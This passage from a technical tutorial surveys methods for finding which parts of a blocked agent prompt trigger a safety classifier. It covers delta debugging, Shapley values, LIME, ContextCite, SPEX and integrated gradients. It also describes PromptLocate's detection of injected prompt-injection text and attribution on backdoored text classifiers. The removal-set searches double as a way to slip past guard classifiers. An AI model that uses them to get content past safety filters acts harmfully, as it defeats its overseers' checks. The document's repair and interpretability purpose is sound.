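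That page contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash, but ddmin returned only one. In case 1 it would also return only one trigger, segment 3, which it finds the same way halving does. Zeller advises fixing the first cause and running the search again if the failure persists, and a developer with a blocked prompt can do the same.

Halving and ddmin don't use scores, so both work when the classifier returns only a verdict. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied ddmin this way to harmless prompts that language models refuse. The search first split each prompt into sentences, and split further into words only when one sentence was left. In "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", it returned "kill". It took an average of 10.6 calls for prompts from XSTest, a set of short questions that sound dangerous but aren't, and 17.7 for the longer prompts from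 OR-Bench, a similar set. Because the refusals came from the models themselves, a second model had to judge whether each reply was a refusal. A developer working with a separate classifier can skip that step because the classifier returns a clear verdict.

### Searching for what to remove

The same algorithm can find a removal set if the developer tests for the absence of the block instead of its presence. Zeller did this with a compiler that crashed on a particular program. Switching on all 31 optimization options prevented the crash, so Zeller searched for the smallest set that still prevented it and found a single option after seven tests. A second run without that option found another.

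For a blocked prompt, the developer searches for the smallest set of segments whose removal makes the classifier allow the rest. In case 1, the search mirrors the table. Removing segments 1–4 doesn't lift the block, and neither does removing 5–8, and the developer arrives at {3, 7} after 16 tests. Case 2 is quicker because removing 1–4 lifts the block, and three more tests narrow this down to segment 3. The developer won't learn from this search that removing segment 7 would also have worked. A developer who needs the database can keep segment 3 in every test and run the search again.

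Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference matters in practice. They searched for a sufficient set and then had GPT-4o reword only those words, such as "terminate" for "kill". On XSTest, whose prompts average about 8 words, this ended an average of 86% of wrongful refusals across six models. On OR-Bench, with about 18 words per prompt, it ended only 52%, whereas rewording the whole prompt ended 64%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to triggers left elsewhere in the prompt, which is the problem in case 1. Some failures may instead occur because the model refuses the new wording. An agent prompt is thousands of times longer than these questions, so it has much more room for a second trigger.

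### When removing text creates a trigger

Both searches can go wrong if removing text raises the classifier's score. Suppose segment 1 is a very long server log instead of a calendar description, and segment 6 is a leaflet on spraying for mosquitoes. The classifier would block the leaflet alone, but in the full prompt the log dilutes it enough that it doesn't trigger the block. The flu report, segment 7, pushes the full prompt over the threshold. A developer who halves this prompt finds that the classifier allows 1–4 and blocks 5–8. They then send 5–6, which the classifier also blocks because the log isn't there to dilute the leaflet. The search ends at the leaflet, even though the classifier would still block the full prompt with the leaflet removed.

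Zeller describes the same fault in a program that fails on unclosed HTML tags. If the input has one closed pair of tags followed by an unclosed tag, the search may split the pair and wrongly identify its opening tag as the cause of the original failure.

The developer can check the result by removing the returned segments from the full prompt. If the classifier still blocks the prompt, either there is another trigger or the search has found one that only exists in the shortened prompt. The search for a removal set doesn't need this check, because it has already tested the full prompt without the segments it returns. The set may not be the smallest possible, but removing it lifts the block.

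It also helps to count only failures that match the original. When Zeller required each crash to happen at the same place in the program as the original, some minimized inputs grew from two or three characters to more than 50, because the shorter ones had been causing a different crash. If the provider returns a policy category with each block, a developer can similarly ignore blocks whose category differs from the original's.

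### Inputs reduced to nonsense

Someone who can see the classifier's scores can better choose which segment to drop next, but the text that remains may make no sense to a person. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a model's prediction, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model, which answered questions about a paragraph of text, correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the single word "did".

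This was typical for that model, whose questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People scored 32% on the shortened questions, compared with 81% on the full ones, and found them hardly more sensible than questions with words deleted at random. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because nobody had trained the models to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the models to be uncertain about the reduced inputs, accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed and the questions shrank less, to 5 words on average, though many still looked odd.

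Later that year, *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) used such reduced inputs as explanations. Its "sufficient input subset" is a minimal set of features that is enough, with everything else masked, for the score to reach a threshold. To find one, the method repeatedly masks whichever remaining feature lowers the score least, until all are masked. It then restores them in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold again. It keeps masking after the score falls below the threshold because the score can recover as more text disappears. With eight segments, this requires computing 36 scores.

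They then mask the whole subset, search the rest of the prompt for another, and repeat until what remains no longer reaches the threshold. In case 1 this finds {*T*} and then {*R*}, which solves the problem of multiple triggers. In case 2 it finds {*T*, *R*}. Removing everything found always changes the decision, but in case 2 this removes twice as much as necessary.

Carter and colleagues object to removal sets because these can be "adversarial artifacts that are hard to interpret", and because they depend on the rest of the input. This objection is reasonable if the goal is to understand what a model has learned. But the dependence does no harm when a developer is repairing a prompt, because the developer will send the rest of it anyway.

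Their sets could be just as strange. On beer reviews, the sentences people had marked as describing the aroma were often not enough for the model to reach its decision. A follow-up on images, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), reports models that stayed confident with 95% of the picture masked, when people could make out nothing in what remained. Averaging several models, or training with parts of the input missing, reduced the problem. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that in newer language models, an average of 61% of the tokens in human-written prompts could be removed without changing how the model continued the text.

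A safety classifier may be less prone to this than the models Feng and colleagues tested. Those models always had to give some answer, whereas blocking is the exception for a classifier, so a meaningless fragment will usually pass. Zhou and colleagues grouped 994 fragments that made GPT-5 refuse and found that all of them concerned safety-related subjects. But they had GPT-5 name the groups, and a fragment on a fitting subject is a plausible explanation for a refusal without necessarily being the real one. Chen and colleagues also found that guards sometimes flag harmless filler once the rest of the prompt is hidden. A search that returns half a sentence about clinic opening hours hasn't necessarily failed, but the developer should test that half-sentence in the full prompt.

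### PromptLocate

The most developed search of this kind is *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a document that a detector has flagged for prompt injection and tries to find exactly which words the attacker added. An injection usually consists of an instruction that diverts the model to another task and some data for that task. The data may be an innocent sentence that no detector would flag.

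The method first cuts each sentence into segments. It represents each word by its embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how a language model uses the word, and computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of neighbouring words. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The method starts a new segment wherever the similarity falls below a threshold. Jia and colleagues tried five thresholds on 556 separate examples and chose 0.

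The second step uses a detector called DataSentinel to find the injected instruction. DataSentinel is a language model that must repeat a secret key while ignoring the text that follows. If it fails, the text probably contained an instruction that interfered with the task. DataSentinel was built to judge whole documents, so Jia and colleagues trained a version on short passages as well. They run the detector on segments 1 to *i* together, rather than on each segment separately, and use binary search to find the smallest *i* for which it flags the text. They mark segment *i*, remove it and search again until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

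The third step looks for injected data among the segments that follow a marked instruction. Suppose *D* is a run of segments just after the instruction and *L* is the text after *D*. GPT-2, a small language model, calculates how likely *L* is with and without *D* before it:

*log P(L | task and earlier clean text) − log P(L | task, earlier clean text and D)*

If the result is positive, *L* follows more naturally without *D*, which suggests that *D* doesn't belong. The method marks the shortest *D* that gives a positive result and leaves surrounding text that the detector classifies as clean. If no *D* meets both conditions, it marks everything up to the next instruction or the end of the document.

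Jia and colleagues measured the overlap between the words PromptLocate located and the words that had been planted, where 1 is a perfect match. PromptLocate scored 0.94 to 0.98 across seven kinds of injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the planted text arrives in the results of an agent's tool calls, it scored 0.81 to 0.96 depending on the environment.

The advantage of cutting by similarity over cutting by sentence depended on where the injection was. With the injection at the end of the document, cutting by sentence did almost as well, scoring 0.96 against 0.97. With injections at random positions, often in the middle of a sentence, cutting by sentence fell to 0.83 and cutting by similarity only to 0.92. Leaving out the search for injected data lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.89.

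The detector was weak on short passages. The unmodified DataSentinel missed 81% of the segments containing planted text when it checked them one at a time, and the tailored version missed 63%. Searching growing groups instead of single segments raised the overlap from 0.55 to 0.92 with the unmodified detector. It made almost no difference with the tailored one (0.97 against 0.96), presumably because the third step recovered most of what the detector had missed. Grouping mattered much more when the researchers split one injection across three product reviews. When the tailored detector checked the reviews one at a time, it missed 32% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine ones. Those rates fell to 2% and 1% when PromptLocate searched the reviews in groups.

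Locating the text took about 11 seconds per document on an RTX A5000, a modest graphics card, and 5.8 seconds on the much faster H100. The time grew from 10 seconds for 76 words to 22 seconds for 356 words, nearly all of it in the second step. These documents are much shorter than an agent's prompt.

Jia and colleagues also compared PromptLocate with leave-one-out, the inclusion test and Shapley values, which scored between 0.21 and 0.78. These scores don't settle how well the three methods explain a classifier's decision, because the researchers applied them to the main model's response and never to the detector's verdict. They measured how the probability of that response changed when segments were added or removed. If the main model ignores an injection, its response may reveal little about where the injection is, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the baselines may also have been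 badly tuned. For half of them, the researchers write that they chose the cut-off that gave the *smallest* similarity to the planted text on their validation examples. They probably meant "largest", but if not, those baselines ran with the worst available setting.

The third step is of little use for a false positive, since there is no planted text to find. The group search in the second step is more promising, and it needs only the classifier's verdicts. In case 1 of the newsletter example, the developer would find that segments 1–3 are the shortest opening stretch that the classifier blocks, and remove segment 3. The classifier still blocks the rest, so they would search again, find segment 7 and remove it too. This gives the removal set {3, 7} after 8 tests, compared with 16 for ddmin. In case 2, they would find segment 7 and finish after 4 tests.

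If adding text never lifts a block, this procedure always returns a minimal removal set. Each segment it removes triggered a block when added to text the classifier had allowed, and would do so again if the developer put it back. If added text can lift a block through dilution, the developer may remove more than necessary, but the search still ends only when the classifier allows what is left. The developer can also choose the order in which the search adds segments, while keeping them in their usual places in the prompt. The search removes the last segment needed for a block, so the developer should start with the segments they can't change.

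## Shapley values and fitted approximations of the classifier

A search for a minimal set produces a list of segments but doesn't measure how much each one raised the score. Someone who can see the classifier's scores can measure this with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known tool for applying Shapley values to machine learning. SHAP treats the parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

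### The formula and its axioms

Suppose the investigator adds the segments to an empty prompt one at a time, in a random order, and notes how far the classifier's score rises with each. A segment's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For segment *i* of *n*, it is:

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out segment *i*, and |*S*| is the number of segments in *S*. The first bracket is a weight, which *Compositional RL* (2026) explains as the share of the *n*! orders in which every member of *S* comes before *i* and every other segment comes after it. The second bracket is the rise in the score when *i* is added to *S*.

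With four segments, the weight is 1/4 when *S* is empty, 1/12 for each set of one or two segments, and 1/4 when *S* contains all three others, so every size of *S* has the same total weight. The term for the empty set is the inclusion test, and the term for the set of all other segments is leave-one-out. The Shapley value averages these two tests with the terms for sets of intermediate size. In a prompt of 100 segments, each of the two tests gets only 1% of the weight.

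Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- The values add up to *v(N) − v(∅)*, the total rise in the score.
- Two segments that always make the same difference get the same value.
- A segment that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If someone adds two scores together, each segment's value for the sum is the sum of its two values.

The uniqueness of the Shapley value depends on the last axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that without this axiom, one could also divide the total equally among all the segments that ever make a difference.

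### What the values miss in the newsletter example

In the four-segment flu newsletter prompt, only the tool descriptions *T* and the retrieved file *R* affect the score, so only their order relative to each other matters. *T* comes before *R* in half of all orders.

| | Case 1: either suffices | Case 2: both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from *T* when it comes before *R* | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
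| Rise from *T* when it comes after *R* | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Shapley value of *T*, and of *R* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *v(TR) − v(T) − v(R) + v(∅)* | 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.6 | 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but the pairwise interaction, shown in the last row, differs. It is the joint effect of the two segments minus the sum of their separate effects. A negative value usually means that the segments are redundant, and a positive value usually means that they work in combination.

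In larger prompts, the interaction between two segments can depend on which other segments are present. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) defines several interaction indices. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction over sets of the other segments, with weights that depend on the size of the set. The Banzhaf index gives every set the same weight.

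With only two segments, the interaction is a segment's leave-one-out score minus its inclusion score, so someone who has run both tests can already calculate it. Pairwise interactions are more useful with many segments, because they show which segments a tool description interacts with, while the two tests can only show that it interacts with something.

Dilution also produces negative interactions. Suppose a leaflet scores 0.7 alone and 0.3 alongside a long server log, while the log alone and the empty prompt both score 0.1. The interaction is −0.4, but the log isn't a second trigger. The investigator can tell because adding the log lowers the score, whereas adding a redundant trigger would leave it the same or raise it.

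The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If two segments each multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 11, either one alone can raise a score from 0.01 to 0.1, and both together can raise it to 0.55. The interaction is then 0.36 on the probability scale and zero on the log-odds scale. Both scales are valid, but a developer who compares two reports should check that they use the same one.

### Estimating the values

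Calculating exact Shapley values requires scoring every possible combination of segments, which is practical only for a handful of segments. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computed exact values for five components of an agent's instructions from all 32 combinations. For longer lists, the investigator has to estimate the values.

The simplest way is to sample orders. The investigator shuffles the segments, adds them one by one to an empty prompt, records each rise, and repeats this with new shuffles. The average rise for each segment estimates its Shapley value. In case 2, each order gives *T* either 0 or 0.8, so the average of 25 orders will typically be off by about 0.08. This method requires no assumptions about how the segments combine. The individual rises are also worth keeping, because averaging removes the difference between the two cases. In case 1, *T* adds a lot when it comes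 before *R* and little when it comes after, and in case 2 the reverse is true.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a regression. The investigator draws random selections of segments, scores each one, and fits a linear model:

*predicted score = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the segments present*

The fit gives a selection of *k* segments out of *n* this weight:

*(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]*

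*C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* segments. With four segments, each selection of one or three gets a weight of 1/4, and each selection of two gets 1/8. The empty and full prompts would get infinite weight, so in practice the fitted model must exactly match the classifier's scores for both. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and all selections included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. This holds even if the classifier is far from linear, so a poor fit doesn't mean that KernelSHAP's values are wrong.

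The regression usually needs fewer scores than sampling orders does. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that the regression gave much more accurate estimates for two decision trees, one of which used only 3 of its 100 features.

SHAP's usual implementation replaces missing features with values from other examples, as if the missing features were independent of the ones it keeps. The corresponding assumption for a prompt is that any segment can be removed without removing the others. This fails for a tool call and its result unless they are treated as one segment.

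The axioms also require each selection to have one fixed score. A general model acting as a judge may give different answers to the same prompt, and the guarantees then fail, as *llmSHAP* (2025) shows for language models with random outputs. *llmSHAP* restores three of the axioms by storing the first answer for each selection and reusing it, but that answer may be unrepresentative.

### LIME and ContextCite

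Other methods also fit a simple surrogate model to the classifier's scores, but their surrogate is meant to predict the classifier's output when segments are removed. Its coefficients are used as the attribution.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits the surrogate mainly to small changes:

1. Make altered copies of the text by removing random words, and score each copy.
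2. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, *exp(−D²/σ²)*, where *D* is the distance between them and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls.
3. Choose a fixed number of words with LASSO, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero.
4. Fit an ordinary weighted regression to the chosen words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

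LIME assumes that the classifier is roughly linear near the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if it isn't, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME's scores also depend on *σ*. With a very small *σ*, only copies that lack exactly one segment affect the fit, so LIME approaches leave-one-out and gives *T* about 0.1 in case 1 and 0.8 in case 2. With a very large *σ*, it gives *T* about 0.4 in both cases. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users choose the weights by rule of thumb, so its coefficients may violate the Shapley axioms.

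Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) compared the methods on text classifiers with a backdoor, where certain planted words control the decision. On three sets of texts, the ten words with the highest Shapley values included 61% to 99% of the planted words, compared with 9% to 50% for LIME. These classifiers vote over random subsets of a text's words, though, so the gap may differ for an ordinary guard model.

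*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) identifies which parts of a long context led a language model to a statement. It removes each sentence with a probability of one half, measures how likely the model is to produce the same statement, and repeats this with new random removals. It then converts the probabilities to log-odds and fits one LASSO regression, whose coefficients are the sentences' scores. To explain why the classifier blocked a prompt, the investigator would use the log-odds of the classifier's score instead.

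ContextCite's main advantage is that it needs few tests. In one example, it estimated the effects of 98 sentences from 32 tests, each with some of the sentences removed. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but LASSO can do well if only a few are far from zero. Usually, only a handful of sentences changed the probability of a given statement in the response by at least a factor of two when removed. When a planted prompt injection changed the response, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

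Repetition is a problem, however. Suppose ten tool descriptions contain the same server name and any one of them is enough to trigger the classifier. Removing each with probability one half removes all ten in only one of 1,024 tests on average, so in 32 tests the score will probably never fall and ContextCite will give every description zero. Shapley values avoid these zeros because they give some weight to very small selections. Whichever of the ten is added first raises the score, so each gets a tenth of the total. The investigator would have to add up those ten values to notice the server name's effect.

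### Checking the fit

The surrogate is meant to predict scores, so the investigator can test it on removals that were not used to fit it. A common measure is *R²*, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead checked whether the surrogate ranked new removals in the right order. This check is less useful for a blocked prompt, because the surrogate could get the order right and still put a prompt on the wrong side of the threshold.

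The newsletter example shows how much the errors can reveal. A linear surrogate fitted to random removals, without LASSO's penalty, gives *T* and *R* coefficients of 0.4 in both cases, just like the Shapley values. Its predictions still differ:

| Segments present | Case 1: predicted | Case 1: actual | Case 2: predicted | Case 2: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither *T* nor *R* | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
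| Only one of them | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

*R²* is 0.78 in case 1 and 0.67 in case 2. The surrogate's predictions for prompts with one trigger are too low in case 1 and too high in case 2, which suggests an interaction. With a threshold of 0.5, the surrogate still predicts every verdict correctly, because its intercept, the prediction for the empty prompt, differs between the two cases. ContextCite's published algorithm returns only the coefficients, so a developer who adapts it should also keep the intercept.

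The test removals should resemble the edits the developer is considering, because a surrogate can do well on prompts with half their text missing and badly on prompts missing one sentence. LIME and ContextCite can also fit verdicts instead of scores, with 1 for a block and 0 for a pass, but each test then provides less information.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) warns that surrogates come without accuracy guarantees and can fail when pieces of the context interact. It proposes an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out result at once. The number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the prompt. The algorithm needs access to the model's weights, and its accuracy guarantee holds only under a condition called stability, which roughly means that the combined effects of many small changes fade quickly.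 Even if the algorithm works perfectly, it finds only the leave-one-out results, which are just 0.1 for *T* and *R* in case 1.

### Grouped values for nested prompts

Shapley values depend on how the investigator divides the prompt. Suppose the agent quoted the whole flu report in an earlier reply, so the prompt contains two copies, *R* and *R′*. Once one copy is present, the other doesn't change the score. In case 1, *T* now gets 0.3 and each copy gets 0.25, so the report's combined share rises from 0.4 to 0.5. In case 2, *T* gets 0.53 and each copy gets 0.13, so the report's share falls to 0.27. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection about redundant columns in a data table, where counting a duplicate as a separate feature changes the values of all the others.

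The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, reduces this problem by grouping the segments. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively. If the investigator puts *R* and *R′* in one group, *T* gets 0.4 again in both cases and the copies get 0.2 each.

Groups can also contain smaller groups. An agent's prompt contains sources, which contain paragraphs, which contain sentences. The permitted orders keep each source together and, within it, each paragraph together. The sentences' values then add up to their paragraph's value, and the paragraphs' values add up to their source's value. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extended the Owen value to several levels in this way for images and kept its axioms. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) applied a hierarchical version to long documents. Sentence structure can also define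 the groups, as it does in *SCAR* (2025) for the words of a model's answer.

As with leave-one-out, the developer can start with whole sources and then divide only those with high values, while still keeping or removing each of the others as a whole.

A search like this could discard the right source at the top level. Leave-one-out would do so in case 1 and the inclusion test in case 2, but a trigger's Shapley value is positive in both. *TracLLM* (2025) relies on this to search long contexts in layers. The paper proves that if any one of several texts is enough to produce an output, or if all of them are needed, the search will keep them all as long as it keeps at least as many pieces at each layer as there are such texts. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and one of those two patterns, so it doesn't cover dilution.

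Grouping by source doesn't help when the copies are in different sources, such as when a reply quotes a file. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) instead groups documents by similarity, to save computation. A developer could do the same with segments, which might put a tool description and a file about the same subject in one group. But the similarity measure may not match what the classifier reacts to.

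*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) used SHAP as a baseline for explaining a model that labels prompts safe or unsafe. It calculated values for word fragments, added them up for each word, and marked words above a tuned cut-off. The sum generally differs from the value the word would have had as a single segment, for the same reason that the values of two copies of the flu report don't add up to the value of a single copy.

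### Interactions among hundreds of segments

A hundred segments form 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 triples, so the investigator can't measure every interaction separately. Earlier methods for calculating interactions handled only up to around 20 segments.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 segments by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few segments. It writes the score as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of segments. A term's sign depends on whether an even or odd number of its segments are missing. In the newsletter example, the sum needs only an average and terms for {*T*}, {*R*} and {*T*, *R*}. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which segments to remove, so that the large terms leave a recognisable pattern in the scores.

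One of its examples is the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single number assign positive values to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identifies their combined effect. On questions whose answers are spread over several sentences, it picked out, from a context of 128 sentences, the three that people had marked. Across 10,000 random test removals per example, SPEX predicted the models' outputs up to about 20% better than methods without interactions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if many interactions matter, and that long lists of interactions are slow to read.

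SPEX needs about 20,000 scores for 100 segments. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using another regularity. When a large set of words had a strong effect, the sets formed by dropping one of its words also had a strong effect more than 80% of the time in the paper's samples. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX fits them to scores from random removals and extracts the strongest interactions. About 200 terms were enough to describe the fitted trees.

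On inputs of 60 to 512 segments, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% better than LASSO's. LASSO stopped improving as the number of removals grew, which suggests that it was limited by its lack of interaction terms. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because Kang and colleagues had measured a negative *R²* for it. That result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because KernelSHAP's weights favour nearly empty and nearly full prompts, while the test removes about half the text.

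Neither team tested a safety classifier. The most similar model they tested was DistilBERT, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. Like Prompt Guard, it is a small encoder. These methods assume sparsity, which may well hold when a guard reacts to a few epidemiology terms. The assumption fits dilution less well, because every segment contributes a little to it.

Thies and colleagues improved on ProxySPEX with ProxySHAP, which calculates interactions exactly from the fitted trees and can use the trees' prediction errors to correct the result. It had lower error than earlier methods across 54 datasets. The correction improved results for single segments and usually for pairs, but could worsen them for larger sets. They recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 segments, which would suit an agent's prompt divided by source.

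### Objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values suffer from the out-of-distribution problem. This is serious for prompts because half the weight goes to selections with fewer than half the segments, which no agent would send. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the replacement for missing features as part of the definition of what SHAP measures, so there is no correct value independent of that choice. Keeping a realistic base in every test helps here, as it does with the inclusion test, but the Shapley values then divide up only the rise in the classifier's score caused by segments outside the base.

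Even exact Shapley values can credit the wrong feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is always 1. If it is "no", the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". When both are "yes", feature 1 alone determines the output, but its SHAP score is 0 and feature 2's is 0.25. This happens because SHAP averages over the possible values of missing features. Fixing feature 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

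Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's formula. They propose a value function based on whether a set of features is enough to guarantee the decision, an idea that *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces to the mathematics of voting. A developer can do something similar by setting *v(S)* to 1 if the classifier blocks *S* and 0 if it doesn't. If adding text never lifts a block, a segment then has a positive value exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A file that only raises the score from 0.8 to 0.85 gets a value of 0. This method also works when the developer can see only the verdict, but it can't distinguish the two cases, because *T* and *R* get 0.5 each in both.

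Estimates can also change from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained models and inputs, using tables of data such as loan applications. For one confident rejection, the three most important features in one run were entirely different from those in another. Much of this variation probably came from the random background examples that SHAP uses to fill in missing features, which a developer who deletes text doesn't need. The selections are still random, however, so it makes sense to repeat the estimate and check whether the same segments rank highest. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. In these experiments, one way of summarising the background examples made SHAP more consistent, but its results could be far from those obtained with the full data.

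For repairing a prompt, the most important objection to Shapley values is that they don't predict the effect of an edit. Kumar and colleagues point out that a feature's Shapley value combines many differences, only one of which is the effect of changing that feature. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In the newsletter prompt, a developer who sees a score of 0.9 and a Shapley value of 0.4 for *T* might expect removing *T* to lower the score to 0.5. The actual score would be 0.8 in case 1 and 0.1 in case 2.

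Shapley values are more useful for deciding what to test next. If they narrow a prompt of 100 segments down to five, the developer can leave the other 95 in place and test all 32 combinations of those five to see directly which removals lift the block.

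## Gradient, attention and relevance methods

All the methods so far alter the prompt and record how the classifier's score or verdict changes. Someone with the classifier's weights can instead leave the prompt alone and trace how the network produced the score. This is usually much faster, because a few passes through the network can estimate each token's contribution. But the results show less directly what would happen if the developer removed part of the prompt.

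### What a gradient measures

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, often a list of several thousand numbers. The gradient of the classifier's score with respect to that embedding is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes with the corresponding number. One backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from output to input, gives the gradients for all tokens.

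The investigator then has to reduce each gradient to a single number. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient's length, which measures the largest change in the output that a small shift in the embedding could cause. A length is never negative, so it can't distinguish tokens that raised the score from tokens that lowered it.

Gradient-times-input keeps the sign. It multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

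*score of token i = Σ eᵢ × ∂F/∂eᵢ*

*F* is the output being explained, and the sum runs over the numbers *eᵢ* in the token's embedding. The result estimates how much *F* would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

That assumption often fails. Suppose a guard blocks the flu newsletter prompt because of the token "influenza" alone. Let *x* be the strength of that token, from 0 for a zero embedding to 1 for the real one, and let the score be *σ*(12*x* − 4), where *σ* is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score is 0.9997 with the token and 0.018 without it. But the curve is almost flat at *x* = 1, with a slope of 0.004, so gradient-times-input gives the token an attribution of only 0.004.

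Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *x′* to the real input *x*:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα*

In the example, the slope reaches 3 a third of the way along the path, and its average over the whole path is 0.98, which is the true effect. In general, the values add up to *F(x) − F(x′)*, much as Shapley values add up to the total rise in the score. The investigator computes the gradient at a number of points along the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points bring the sum within 5% of the difference in *F*. If the values don't add up to that difference, the investigator should use more points.

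A simpler remedy for this particular example is to differentiate the logit, the number that goes into *σ*. Here it is 12*x* − 4, so its slope is 12 everywhere. This doesn't help with saturation deeper in the network, which can happen when two segments are redundant. Suppose *T* and *R* now stand for the strengths of the tool descriptions and the retrieved file, again from 0 to 1:

| | Case 1: either suffices | Case 2: both needed |
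|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 + 8 × min(1, *T* + *R*) | −4 + 8 × max(0, *T* + *R* − 1) |
| Leave-one-out, for *T* and for *R* | 0 | 8 |
| Gradient-times-input, for each | 0 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, for each | 4 | 4 |

Here, gradient-times-input misses what leave-one-out misses. Integrated gradients gives the same values as Shapley's formula, so it can't distinguish the two cases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that it does not address interactions between features.

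They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Others found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness under four other sets of axioms. These proofs don't determine which baseline to use, and the attribution values depend heavily on the baseline.

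### Choosing the baseline

The usual baseline for text is an embedding of zeros, which is easy to set up but unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Hase and colleagues found that zeroing embeddings hurt a classifier's accuracy much more than using mask tokens did. The points along the path are also unlike the training data, because no token has an embedding halfway between zero and "influenza". Using a padding or mask token as the baseline fixes the problem with the baseline but not the one with the path. Another option is neutral text of the same length, such as an article about bridges. The values then show which tokens made the classifier score the file higher than that text.

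A guard model's input also contains its own instructions and often the policy text. It makes sense to keep the instructions and policy fixed and move only the prompt's tokens along the path. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) used a similar method to explain a chat model's replies, with a baseline of zeros for the users' words only. As with the inclusion test, the investigator should also score the baseline.

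### From tokens to segments and spans

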